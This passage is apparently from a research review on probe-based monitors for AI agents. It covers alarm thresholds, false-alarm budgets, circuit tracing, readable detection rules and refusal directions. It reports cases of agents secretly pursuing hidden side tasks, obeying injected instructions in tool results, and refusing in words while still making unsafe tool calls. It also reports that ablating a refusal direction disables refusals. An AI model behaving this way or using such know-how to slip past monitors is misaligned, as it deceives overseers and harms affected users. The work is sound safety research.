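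The classifier would also raise too many false alarms. At a threshold that catches 95% of the errors, it flags 37% of the correct arithmetic steps and about 80% of the correct steps in GSM8K. Only 0.2% of the logic steps were wrong, so in 100,000 such steps the classifier would catch 190 of the 200 errors but also flag about 79,000 correct steps.

The graph's shape may not carry most of the signal. When Zhao and colleagues removed the measures of how the nodes connect, the AUROC on arithmetic fell only from 0.92 to 0.91. Removing the statistics on the features' activations and influence lowered it to 0.88. If activation strengths account for much of the larger drop, a classifier could use them without building a graph, which would take less compute.

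The graphs helped Zhao and colleagues find the cause of an error. In 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model added 5 and 9 correctly but then multiplied the sum by 7 too early. The classifier flagged the step, and the graph contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero and ran the step again, the model added 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. Two repairs are too few to estimate how often this would work, but a probe's score alone would not have identified a feature to change. Zhao and colleagues consider their method too computationally intensive for practical verification and present it as a scientific instrument.

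### Readable rules without tracing

A developer who mainly wants to know why an alarm went off can build the detector from parts that people can read. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, do this with 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, creating content or discussing payment. For each element, they collect short example texts, ask the model to revise them while thinking about the element, and record its activations. A small neural network learns to recognise the elements at each token, and a written rule combines them. The rule for phishing, for example, is

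create content AND (click or enter OR provide or give OR personal information)

When the rule fires, the user can see which elements were present and at which tokens. The system's owner can rewrite the rule without retraining the network, as long as the new version uses the same elements. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* compares the approach to Snort and YARA, whose users share written rules for detecting computer attacks, and describes GAVEL as still a research project.

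Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on conversations in nine categories of misuse, including phishing, racist content and romance scams. On Mistral-7B, GAVEL's AUROC was at least 0.98 in every category, and its false-alarm rates on harmless conversations about related subjects were 0% to 2%. A classifier trained directly on the nine categories had a false-alarm rate of 7% on average and 35% for phishing. GAVEL added about 0.2 milliseconds to the 32 milliseconds the model needed for each token.

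GPT-4.1 wrote both the misuse and the harmless conversations, which probably made the test easier than real traffic. On UltraChat, a collection of general conversations, GAVEL flagged 8.8%. The phishing rule could cause false alarms because it also fits an honest newsletter that asks readers to click a link. In the experiments, a rule's elements usually counted if they appeared anywhere in the conversation, so an agent could satisfy the rule by writing a report at step 3 and handling a customer's address at step 90. A shorter window would prevent this but might miss a scam that develops slowly.

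An advantage of readable rules is that a developer can notice such problems before any alarm goes off. But the network's detections are not readable in the same way. If it misclassifies a joke as a threat, the user can see at which word it detected a threat, but not why. A text monitor can also give a reason for its verdict, and GPT-4 detected openly written misuse about as well as GAVEL did. However, a language model's explanation may not match what led to its verdict, whereas GAVEL's rule determines the alarm.

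*GateWatch* builds its rules from features in ready-made dictionaries instead of a list of elements chosen in advance. It records whether each feature fires at the last token, anywhere in the text or at least twice. It then ranks features by the difference in how often they fire in the two classes. If a feature fires in 70% of spam messages and 10% of other messages, its score is 0.6. The system tries several combinations of the best features using AND, OR, NOT and XOR (exactly one of two), and keeps the rule that does best on separate validation data.

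*GateWatch* calls these rules Boolean circuits, a term from electronics. Each one is a classifier that takes features as inputs and returns a yes or no. Unlike a traced circuit, it doesn't describe how the model's features influence one another. GateWatch selects its input features only because they correlate with the label, so they may have played no part in what the model did.

Even so, such a rule may be better than an attribution graph for finding where the detector relies on coincidences in its training data, because the whole rule is visible. The rules use 3.8 features on average. One rule for detecting clickbait uses features for emotion, criticism, gossip and punctuation, so a reader can see at once that punctuation may be one such coincidence. The feature labels can still mislead, because a language model wrote them and some are vague or wrong.

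Across 24 classification tasks on Gemma-2-9B, the rules were correct 80.5% of the time. A probe using all 16,384 features from one layer reached 81.7%, and the best probe on raw activations reached 83.8%. But the rules could use every layer and token, while the probes used only the last token at layer 20. When limited to that token and layer, the rules scored 7.6 percentage points below the probe that used all the features.

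The rules beat the full-feature probe by 2.6 points on tasks where the answer depends on which concepts appear in a text, such as spam detection, but trailed it by 5.6 points on tasks where the answer depends on how parts of a text relate. Many questions about agents are of the second kind. For example, whether an agent may delete a file depends on how the command relates to the user's instructions, so a rule that only detects "deletion" and "file" isn't enough to decide it.

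GateWatch's strongest result is its efficiency. With 1,000 monitors running beside it, the model kept 97% to 98% of its normal output speed. Probes that contained small neural networks or used full dictionaries reduced this to 66% to 81% when they also read every layer and token. Simple linear probes kept 95% to 96%, so GateWatch's main advantage over them is readability. Some of the 1,000 monitors were artificial, and the test measured only their overhead. GateWatch has not been evaluated on live agents.

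### Alarm investigations and probe design

The evidence does not support circuit tracing as a live detector, since it needs far more computation than probes or readable rules and often produces no useful explanation.

Circuit tracing is better suited to investigating an alarm, because the investigator can pick one step and spend hours on it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an attribution graph this way to check a natural language autoencoder's account of why Claude had ignored a rigged calculator. The faster tracing method in *ADAG* might make it practical to examine several steps of a trajectory. Outside researchers can also do this work on open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for producing graphs, and Neuronpedia hosts an interface for exploring them. Neuronpedia reports that researchers from five organisations have collaborated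 to replicate and extend the method.

An investigator needs the exact input and the same version of the model, since each graph describes the model's processing of a single prompt. A failed trace should not count in the agent's favour. If three in four attempts yield little, a graph with no sign of deception is weak evidence that there was none.

Tracing can also help developers decide where to place a probe. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet and found features for the final word, "rabbit", already active at the line break before the second line. Changing these features affected the rhyme only when the change was made at that line break. A probe for the planned word would therefore have to read that token, and one that read only the last token might miss the plan. But the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. *GateWatch*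 also improved when it read more layers and tokens, from 72.8% with one of each to 79.3% with all of them, averaged over several versions of the system. It did this by searching labeled examples, without tracing, so a developer should compare a probe based on a graph with one that comes from such a search.

Tracing has a clearer advantage when a probe has already made mistakes. A developer could trace 30 of its false alarms to see whether many run through the same irrelevant feature and, if so, add harmless examples containing that feature to the training data. At three hours per trace, the work would take 90 hours and, at Lindsey and colleagues' success rate, yield seven or eight useful graphs. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend on a probe that will score millions of steps.

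## The case that a good probe score is not yet a usable alarm

Most of the probe results so far are AUROCs, but anyone running a monitor must choose one threshold and deal with every resulting alarm. Xueping Gao, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, audited probes in four settings to see whether good AUROCs led to usable alarms. In each setting, Gao set thresholds on harmless cases separate from the test data, then counted detections and false alarms. None of the four monitors met the audit's standard for a working alarm, although activations improved detection in two settings.

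### Why a high AUROC can mislead

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag half of an agent's harmless work. Suppose an operator will accept flags on at most 5% of harmless tasks, and two probes each score 100 harmful and 100 harmless tasks. Probe A ranks 90 of the harmful tasks above every harmless one and the other 10 below them all. Probe B ranks every harmful task above 90 of the harmless ones but below the remaining 10. Each probe orders 9,000 of the 10,000 pairs correctly, so both have an AUROC of 0.90. Probe A can catch 90% of the harmful tasks with no false alarms, while probe B can't catch any without also flagging 10% of the harmless tasks, twice the operator's limit.

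Gao found a milder case in real data on refusals. Optimizing a probe only for false-alarm rates below 10% lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. But with a threshold set for at most 10% false alarms, it detected 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8% and raised fewer false alarms. The method is unproven, because Gao tried it after seeing the test results and a version aimed at a 5% limit cut detection from 71.9% to 57.4%. Still, a developer who chooses the probe with the best AUROC may end up with a worse alarm.

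A probe can also get a high AUROC by detecting something other than the danger itself. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a probe to recognise prompt injections in web pages shown to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads screenshots. When the injection was a visible banner, the probe's AUROC was 0.998. They then filled the banner with gibberish of the same length, position, font and colour. The probe still separated these pages from ordinary ones, with an AUROC whose margin of error overlapped the original result. With only 20 test pairs, they couldn't show that the probe scored real injections higher than gibberish.

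If the probe responds mostly to the presence of a banner, it would raise an alarm at every cookie notice, though Li and colleagues don't conclude that it ignores what the banner says. Their tests with injections hidden in a page's text had a similar problem, because the injections made the input longer. A classifier given only four numbers, including how much longer the input was than its clean version, separated the two groups perfectly, while the probes scored 0.71 and 0.77. A deployed monitor wouldn't have the clean version to compare against.

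### From steps to tasks

An operator pays for false alarms by the task. One alarm in a 20-step task may be enough to stop the agent or call a person, and Vasudev and colleagues found that interrupting an agent can itself make the task fail. Let p be the chance of a false alarm at one harmless step and n the number of steps. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance that no step raises an alarm is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false alarm in the task is

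1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| False-alarm rate per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% | 92.3% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% | 39.5% |
| 0.256% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 12.0% |

The last row comes from solving the formula for p. To keep the false-alarm rate for a 20-step task at 5%, the rate per step must be 1 − 0.95^(1/20), or about 0.26%, which is one false alarm in roughly 390 harmless steps.

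A probe's errors within a task are rarely independent. An agent cleaning up a database may write "delete" at step after step, and a probe that overreacts to the word will probably do so each time. A 5% false alarm rate per step is still only 5% per task if all the false alarms fall in the same tasks, but the rates add up if no two fall in the same task. Gao notes that with n steps and a per-step rate of p, the per-task rate can lie anywhere between p and n × p, up to a maximum of 100%. For 20 steps at 5%, the range is 5% to 100%. Testing more individual steps will not narrow it, so the operator has to count alarms over whole tasks. A developer who wants to guarantee a per-task rate of at most 5%, however the errors are related, can divide 5% by 20 to get a per-step limit of 0.25%, barely stricter than the figure for independent errors.

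Repeated readings help detection too. If an agent takes ten harmful steps and the probe has an independent 20% chance of catching each one, it will catch at least one in 89% of cases. A strict threshold may therefore be acceptable against slow sabotage. It is much less useful against a single command that wipes a server, because the probe gets only one chance to catch it. Even for slow sabotage, the detection rate may be lower than 89%, because whatever makes the probe miss one harmful step may make it miss the rest.

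Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) already count this way in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, treating a whole output as flagged if any part of it crosses the threshold. They set thresholds for models that check text, and false alarms stayed within the chosen limits on mathematics problems and on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. However, detection depended on the checker. One trained for the task caught nearly all the harmful outputs in its test, while a general-purpose checker caught fewer than 80% in a different test.

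An alarm also has to come in time. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that reads an agent's text record and predicts whether the run will fail. With the threshold set to flag 10% of successful runs, the monitor caught between 56.1% and 93.0% of failed runs on average, depending on the benchmark. Two simpler detectors caught 81% to 100% on three of the four benchmarks, but their alarms came just before the runs ended, too late to prevent much.

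### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

To set a threshold, an operator scores a sample of harmless tasks and picks a value that few or none of them exceed. If the sample contains only easy tasks, the threshold will be too low for real use.

The most cautious choice is to raise an alarm only when a task scores higher than every harmless task in the sample. This threshold breaks a 5% limit only if all the sampled tasks came from the lower-scoring 95% of harmless traffic. For m independent tasks, the chance of that is 0.95ᵐ, which is 5.1% for 58 tasks and 4.8% for 59. An operator who wants 95% confidence in a 5% limit therefore needs at least 59 harmless tasks. Gao gives the general rule as

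m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

where α is the false-alarm limit, which Gao calls the budget, and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. With δ at 5%, a 10% budget needs 29 tasks and a 1% budget needs 299. The rate of one in 100,000 that would allow a probe to stop agents by itself in the earlier example of a million exchanges would need about 300,000.

These must be whole, independent tasks, each represented by its highest-scoring step, so sixty steps from three tasks count as three cases. Using the highest score accounts for the effect of repeated readings, no matter how their errors depend on one another.

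Fifty-nine cases, the minimum sample, are enough to limit false alarms, but they don't guarantee any level of detection. One odd harmless task in a sample that small can push the threshold so high that the probe catches very little. A larger sample reduces this problem because the operator can allow a few harmless tasks to score above the threshold. In one test with 372 cases, Gao could set the threshold at the 12th-highest score and stay within the 5% false-alarm budget.

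Schirmer and colleagues also describe a weaker guarantee, that the false-alarm rate stays within the budget on average over many possible samples. For a 5% budget, this needs only 19 cases. But an operator has just one sample, and if the threshold is set at the highest of its 19 scores, there is a 38% chance that the false-alarm rate will exceed 5%. Huang and colleagues' 10% limit has this weaker kind of guarantee.

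*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), a study of robot instructions that imply harm, shows how testing too few cases can make an alarm threshold unreliable. It set each threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate using only 40 to 47 harmless instructions, so every threshold depended on the single highest-scoring instruction. One probe scored these instructions so low that its threshold came out at 0.0009. It then flagged 6 of 10 harmless instructions for turning on a stove, a task left out of its training. The paper treats its alarm rates as indicative only.

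### Four tests of probes as alarms

Gao compared three monitors in each setting, one using text, one using activations and one using both. The thresholds had to meet false-alarm budgets of 5% and 10% with 95% confidence, and Gao required at least 80% detection at both budgets. Gao chose the 80% figure, and a reasonable operator could choose another. The table shows the actual false-alarm rate on the test data in brackets.

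| Setting and monitor | AUROC | Detection, 5% budget | Detection, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs, text | 0.940 | 37.8% (0.3%) | 66.6% (5.0%) |
| High-stakes inputs, both | 0.957 | 64.2% (0.7%) | 74.2% (2.3%) |
| Refusal prediction, text | 0.899 | 61.3% (4.7%) | 74.1% (11.8%) |
| Refusal prediction, both | 0.935 | 71.9% (2.4%) | 78.2% (9.1%) |
| AgentDojo, text | 0.786 | 5.3% (2.7%) | 57.9% (20.0%) |
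| AgentDojo, both | 0.799 | 2.6% (0%) | 57.9% (20.0%) |
| ST-WebAgentBench, text | 0.850 | no threshold | no threshold |
| ST-WebAgentBench, both | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

The high-stakes test reuses data from McKenzie and colleagues' study. Gao had only 69 harmless cases for setting thresholds, so the 5% false-alarm threshold had to sit at the highest score among them. In the test, it flagged only 0.7% of harmless inputs. The 64.2% detection rate was therefore measured at a much stricter setting than 5%, and a larger sample of harmless cases would probably have allowed a lower threshold and more detections.

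In the refusal test, the monitor predicts, before Llama-3.2-3B writes anything, whether it will decline a request. A false alarm is a flagged request that the model goes on to answer. The combined monitor used most of its 10% false-alarm budget and still detected fewer than 80% of refusals, so the small sample explains less of the shortfall here. Too many refused requests scored no higher than some of the answered ones. About a fifth of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data. On the 762 new ones, detection was slightly lower, at 70.7% and 77.4%.

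AgentDojo tests whether agents follow instructions hidden in the results their tools return. The agent was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the monitor read its activations just after it received the hidden instruction and before its next action. Gao ran each case ten times, because a real system might retry a task. A case counted toward false alarms if the agent ignored the instruction in at least one attempt, and toward detection if it obeyed in at least one. 75 cases counted toward false alarms and 38 toward detection, including 31 that counted toward both.

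One monitor, which averaged the activations over the whole input, had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the 5% budget it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed, and at the 10% budget it detected four. Gao's main activation monitor, which read only the last token, detected 20 of the 38 at the 10% budget, but its false-alarm rate was 18.7%. The combined monitor detected 22, with a false-alarm rate of 20.0%.

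The gap between an AUROC of 0.922 and zero detections is smaller than it looks, because the AUROC compares single attempts while the detection rate covers sets of ten. Gao leaves this pair out of a chart for that reason. The last-token monitor's AUROC was only 0.803 when measured by case. More attempts also give harmless runs more chances to score high, which raises the threshold. In a later check with one attempt per case, the combined monitor caught 2 of 14 harmful cases at the 5% budget, while the text monitor caught 5. The retry design probably explains part of the failure, but the activations did not help even with one attempt per case.

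The last-token monitor raised false alarms at twice its budgeted rate. If the harmless test cases had come from the same population as the ones used to set the threshold, it would have had only about a 0.2% chance of flagging that many. Gao concludes that the two sets differed, even though the agent and the benchmark were the same. The text monitor exceeded its budget by just as much, so this is a problem for thresholds in general. A monitor can also stay within its budget on average and still make an agent nearly unusable for one kind of work. At the 5% budget, the text monitor's false-alarm rate was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks that used the messaging tool Slack, which accounted for both of its false alarms.

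ST-WebAgentBench tests agents in SuiteCRM, a web application for managing customer records, and the monitor predicts whether the task will fail. Using activations alone, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.874. The test runs produced 2,237 readings, but these were not all independent, because many came from the same run or from runs of the same kind of task. For setting thresholds, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% false-alarm budget. Gao therefore set no threshold and did not count the resulting lack of false alarms as a success. If Gao had used the highest of the 23 scores as the threshold, confidence that the false-alarm rate was within 10% would have been 91%. Schirmer and colleagues' weaker guarantee would have accepted the sample for either budget.

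### How far the audit reaches

Activations helped in the first two settings. Adding them to the text monitor raised detection at the 5% budget by 26 percentage points for high-stakes inputs and 11 points for refusals. At the 10% budget, the gains were 8 and 4 points, and the 8-point gain could be due to chance. The text monitor for high-stakes inputs was a weak baseline because it used only the words in the text, while the one for refusals also used predictions from a 14-billion-parameter language model.

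The audit has a single author, and its two agent tests probed one layer of one small model. The AgentDojo test covered one type of attack, and its 38 harmful cases fell short of the 40 Gao had required in advance. The high-stakes and refusal tests reused benchmarks whose earlier results Gao had seen. Four chosen settings are enough to show that a good AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable alarm, but not to estimate how often probes fail as alarms.

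Results on larger models are more encouraging. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts to detect statements that a model believes are false. After each of an agent's tool calls, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". In SHADE-Arena, where some agents secretly pursue a second task, their best AUROC was 0.987. On a 397-billion-parameter Qwen agent, one probe flagged 73.0% of the steps taken after the secret task began, with false alarms on 1% of harmless steps. At the same false alarm rate, this was at least 25 percentage points more than a large language model flagged when it read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. With false alarms on 5% of harmless steps, the probe flagged 93.6%.

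However, these false-alarm rates are per step. The 700 runs contained 16,896 harmless steps, or about 24 per run. If errors were independent, a 1% rate per step would cause a false alarm in about 21% of harmless runs of that length, and a 5% rate in about 71%. The true figures could be much lower if errors cluster in a few runs. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set the thresholds on the same harmless steps they used for testing, so the results don't show whether a threshold would give the same false-alarm rate on new steps. On a second benchmark with long runs, their general question produced too many false alarms, so they asked about a "hidden side task" instead. That wording suits a test in which the researchers know what the agent is hiding. They acknowledge that false alarms may be a challenge in real use.

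A probe that only escalates cases to a second monitor can be useful with a higher false-alarm rate, and Gao accepts that probes may be useful in such a cascade. How high the rate can be depends on how much the second monitor reads after each alarm. Suppose a probe has a 5% false-alarm rate per step on harmless 20-step tasks. If the second monitor reads only the flagged steps, it reads an average of one step per task, or 5% of the steps, whether or not the errors are independent. But if it rereads the whole task after any alarm, independent errors would make it reread 64% of harmless tasks, which would remove most of the saving.

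If the second monitor wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless steps it receives, false alarms reach a person on 1% of 5% of steps, or 0.05%. Over a 20-step task, the chance of a false alarm is about 1%, well below the 5% limit that the probe could not meet alone. The calculation assumes that the second monitor's mistakes are unrelated across steps and that it is no more likely to err on the steps that fooled the probe.

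On AgentDojo, however, a second monitor would never have seen the 18 harmful cases that Gao's last-token monitor missed at the 10% budget.

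## Do refusal probes carry over from chat to tool use?

In Gao's refusal test, a monitor predicted whether a chat model would decline a request. A chatbot produces only text, so if it declines a harmful request, its operator has nothing else to check. An agent also makes tool calls, so it can decline a request in its text and still make the harmful call.

A refusal probe may track any of three things: that the request is harmful, that the model will decline in words, or that the agent will not act. These mostly coincide in chat, so a probe trained on chat can learn any of them and score about equally well, but they can differ when an agent uses tools. A moderator may ask an agent to fetch a hateful web page to classify it, and the agent should fetch it even though the topic is harmful. An agent asked to tidy a shared folder may delete the only copy of a contract, even though the request was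 harmless and gave the model no reason to decline. The operator most needs to know about the action, because what the agent writes about a deletion does not undo it.

### The single refusal direction

The idea that one direction in a model's activations controls refusal comes from Arditi and colleagues. They found the direction in models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters by subtracting the average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. They read the activations at the tokens that the chat format places after the user's request, just before the model's reply. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. The direction therefore has a causal effect on refusal.

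Arditi and colleagues sorted their prompts by whether the request was harmful, and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Their result links two of the things a refusal probe may track, the harmfulness of the request and the wording of the reply, but it doesn't cover tool calls.

Later work separated the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction. Researchers compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.16, moving an activation one unit along the first raises its score on the second by only 0.16.

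*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that steering Llama 3 along either a harmfulness direction or a refusal direction can make it refuse harmless instructions, but the two directions have opposite effects in a task designed to distinguish them. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. In the multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), the cosine never exceeds 0.10. Harmful and harmless requests differ most in that model's middle layers, while the change that accompanies a refusal grows toward the later layers. Such a model could detect harm in several languages and still refuse more often in some than in others.

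### Refusals that have nothing to do with harm

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* derives its 11 refusal directions from 11 sets of prompts. Six sets concern safety or content policy. Two contain prompts that ask for something the model cannot do or treat it as if it had a body, two contain prompts that are too vague or incomplete to answer, and one contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

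The directions for these sets typically have cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, though some pairs are nearly perpendicular. The safety directions form one cluster, and those for missing abilities and unclear requests form another.

Steering hides these differences. The researchers assembled 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts so that the unsteered model refused half of each. At the strength they report for Gemma-2-9B, steering along any of the 11 directions made the model refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The share of correct decisions stayed at about half, so the model got no better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. With some directions the model stressed that it was not human, and with others it wrote that it did not understand.

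Features from trained dictionaries help explain this. For each set, the researchers picked the features that fired more often on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. A small core of features recurred across the sets, while a larger number, such as features for legal disclaimers, were specific to one or a few sets. If a probe relies on the shared core, it will also score high when an agent declines because it has no access to a calendar. Agents often run into missing files and permissions, so a high refusal score would be weak evidence that anyone had asked for something harmful.

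Models also refuse harmless questions by saying they don't know the answer. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 factual questions to three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. When the models didn't give the right answer, they either declined to answer or made up an answer. Kazei trained a probe on the last token of the prompt to predict which would happen, and compared it with classifiers that used only information about the question. The probe was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points more accurate on Gemma 2 2B. On Llama 3.2 3B, the difference was within the noise.

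On Qwen, the probe had learned to predict the first words of the reply. Qwen's refusals nearly always began with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the ten tokens most closely tied to the probe's direction were all versions of "as". Kazei then took 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly and pushed its activations toward refusal. At the two highest strengths, at least 97% of the replies opened with refusal wording, but only 30% ended as refusals. In most of the others, Qwen wrote the cautious opening and then answered anyway. A probe that detects the opening would have misclassified most of these replies, and an agent could also follow a cautious opening with a tool call.

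Kazei regards this direction as distinct from the safety-refusal direction but did not test whether the two coincide. The separate clusters in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* are better evidence of a difference, although they concern missing abilities and unclear questions more than missing facts. Low cosines between directions don't prove that a model has separate mechanisms. Kazei extracted the refusal direction from Qwen in three ways and got vectors 50° to 81° apart (cosines of about 0.64 to 0.16), yet steering the model along any of the three had nearly the same effect.

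### Declining in words and acting anyway

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) provides evidence that leading models do this. It tests six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six regulated fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals. A run counts as safe in text if the final message refuses and contains no private data, and as safe in tool calls if the model attempted no call forbidden by a fixed set of rules.

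Every model had runs that were safe in text but not in tool calls. Even with a system prompt that told the model to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool, there were 219 such runs. That is about 5% of the roughly 4,500 adversarial runs with that prompt, assuming the runs were divided evenly among the three system prompts. Because Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the text after the last tool call, the refusal always came too late to prevent any of the calls. A refusal probe that ran just before the final message could predict the refusal correctly, but too late to give the operator a useful warning.

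In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) measured how often models that call a tool for a harmful task also refuse the task in the same turn. They gave seven open models a harmful task and the address of a web page it required, and recorded whether each model called a tool to fetch the page. A written refusal accompanied 33.6% of the calls, ranging from zero for Mistral-7B to 47% for Mistral-Nemo-12B. Fetching a page does little damage in itself, and the study doesn't cover tools that send messages or make payments.

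In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model that refuses a request in chat makes an unsafe call when it gets a matching request and the tools to carry it out. They gave each model 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, divided into 384 harmful and 384 harmless sets of three. Each set had a plain chat version, a version with tools, and a version with tools and added pressure to use them. They used twenty rules to check the calls for violations such as retrieving protected health data or leaving a required approval blank. The rules also flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of the harmless runs with tools, so a small part of the measured gap between chat and tool use may be error.

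The main measure counts only requests that the model refused in chat. Qwen3-14B refused 75% of the 384 requests, or about 289. With tools and no added pressure, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289, or 52%. The table's third column gives this percentage for each model. The AUROC column shows how well a low score on the refusal direction predicted an unsafe call. The last column shows how many unsafe calls disappeared when the researchers restored that score to its level in chat.

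| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call despite refusing in chat | AUROC | Unsafe calls prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 0.81 | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 0.76 | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 0.86 | 13% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 0.79 | 90% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 0.77 | 34% |

A model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicts its behaviour with tools. Qwen and Llama refuse equally often in chat, but the gap between chat and tool use is more than twice as large for Qwen. Command R appears safest mainly because it rarely uses tools. It made tool calls on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

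Pressure was not the main cause of the gap. It raised the rate of unsafe calls to 66% in Qwen and 35% in Mistral, but the other three models did no worse. Safety instructions in the system prompt made more difference. Compared with a neutral prompt, they reduced the rate from 25% to 3% in Gemma and from 37% to 11% in Llama, but Qwen still made unsafe calls on 39% of the requests it had refused in chat.

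These figures compare separate runs, so they don't show how often a model declines and acts in the same turn. Gupta and colleagues give two examples of this from Gemma. In one, the model wrote that it would not actually execute a search for a privileged legal file, but the log for that turn contains the search. Unlike the chat prompts, the prompts with tools also include the tools' names and instructions to use them, so part of the gap may come from the wording rather than the presence of tools.

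### How far the refusal direction explains the gap

Gupta and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from harmful and harmless chat requests, and a refusal direction from harmful requests that the model either refused or answered. The cosine between the two was 0.69 to 0.86 across the five models, far above the 0.16 in GPT-OSS. The choice of token probably explains much of the difference. Gupta and colleagues took both directions from the last token before the reply, while *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* takes its harm direction from the user's instruction. A model may represent harm while processing the request, then combine that signal with the one for refusal by the time it replies. If so, a probe on the instruction will mostly detect harm, but a probe at the last token will not easily separate a harmful request from a coming refusal.

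Even at the last token, the two directions are 31° to 46° apart. For the rest of their analysis, Gupta and colleagues use the harmfulness direction as the refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues did.

With tools available, the average score of harmful requests on this direction fell in four of the five models, all except Llama. A threshold set on chat may therefore be wrong for an agent. Suppose requests that a model refuses score about 5 in chat, and the operator predicts a refusal whenever the score is above 3. If tools lower all scores by 2.5, a request that the agent will still refuse scores 2.5, and the operator wrongly predicts that it will comply. The AUROC would not change, because the scores stay in the same order.

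The refusal direction can also change when prompts include tools. Gupta and colleagues recomputed it from such prompts and compared it with the chat version. The cosine similarity was 0.74 to 0.80 in Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, but only 0.39 in Command R and 0.21 in Llama. Yet the chat direction predicted unsafe tool calls best in Llama, so it can be a useful signal even when the two versions aren't closely aligned.

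The direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Most of an agent's ordinary work is harmless and also scores low, so an operator could not raise an alarm at every low score. A low score is suspicious only if something else has already identified the request as harmful.

To test whether the weaker signal causes the unsafe calls, Gupta and colleagues reset each tool run's score to its value on the matching chat prompt. If a request scored 5 in chat and 2 with tools, they raised the tool score to 5. This prevented between 13% and 34% of the unsafe calls in four models, and 90% in Gemma, which made few unsafe calls to begin with. In most of the prevented cases, the model made no call at all. When the models still made a call, it was unsafe 80% to 96% of the time.

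Steering toward refusal had a similar effect. At the highest strength that left Qwen's output coherent, the model made unsafe calls on 24% of harmful requests, down from 54%, but its tool use on harmless requests also fell, from 66% to 48%. In Mistral and Llama, a strength that removed nearly all unsafe calls also removed about nine in ten harmless ones. Weaker steering cut Mistral's unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without reducing harmless tool use.

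The direction therefore somewhat affects whether a model acts, but has little effect on whether its action is safe. Refusal could still play a larger role, because the interventions changed only one direction at one layer, and the model may represent refusal in several places. The direction is also less reliable than it was in Arditi and colleagues' study. Adding it made Qwen refuse 33% of harmless chat requests and Llama 24%, but had almost no effect on Mistral or Gemma.

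Nawal and colleagues found an equally uneven link between refusal in text and refusal in tool use. Steering along a direction for written refusal changed the rate of harmful tool calls in four of their seven models, with effects ranging from a drop of 71 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo to a rise of 12 in Qwen2.5-7B. They also trained the models on 80 written refusals that involved no tools. In three models, this lowered the rate of harmful calls by 20 to 62 points and preserved nearly all harmless calls, so refusal in text can carry over to actions. In the other four, the same training damaged ordinary tool use. They ran the training only once per model.

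### One request and three probes

Suppose an employee asks a company's HR agent for a colleague's salary and home address. The agent replies that it cannot share private information, but in the same turn it queries the staff database with private fields included, and the database returns the record.

Three probes monitor the agent. The harm probe and the refusal probe score the request when it arrives, and the action probe scores the activation just before each tool call. Scores range from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as positive. The table compares this case with three others. Its scores are invented and assume that every probe works as intended.

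| What the agent does | Harm probe | Refusal probe | Action probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines and makes no call | 0.92 | 0.88 | no call to score |
| Declines but makes the call | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Agrees and makes the call | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Makes the same call for an authorised payroll manager | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

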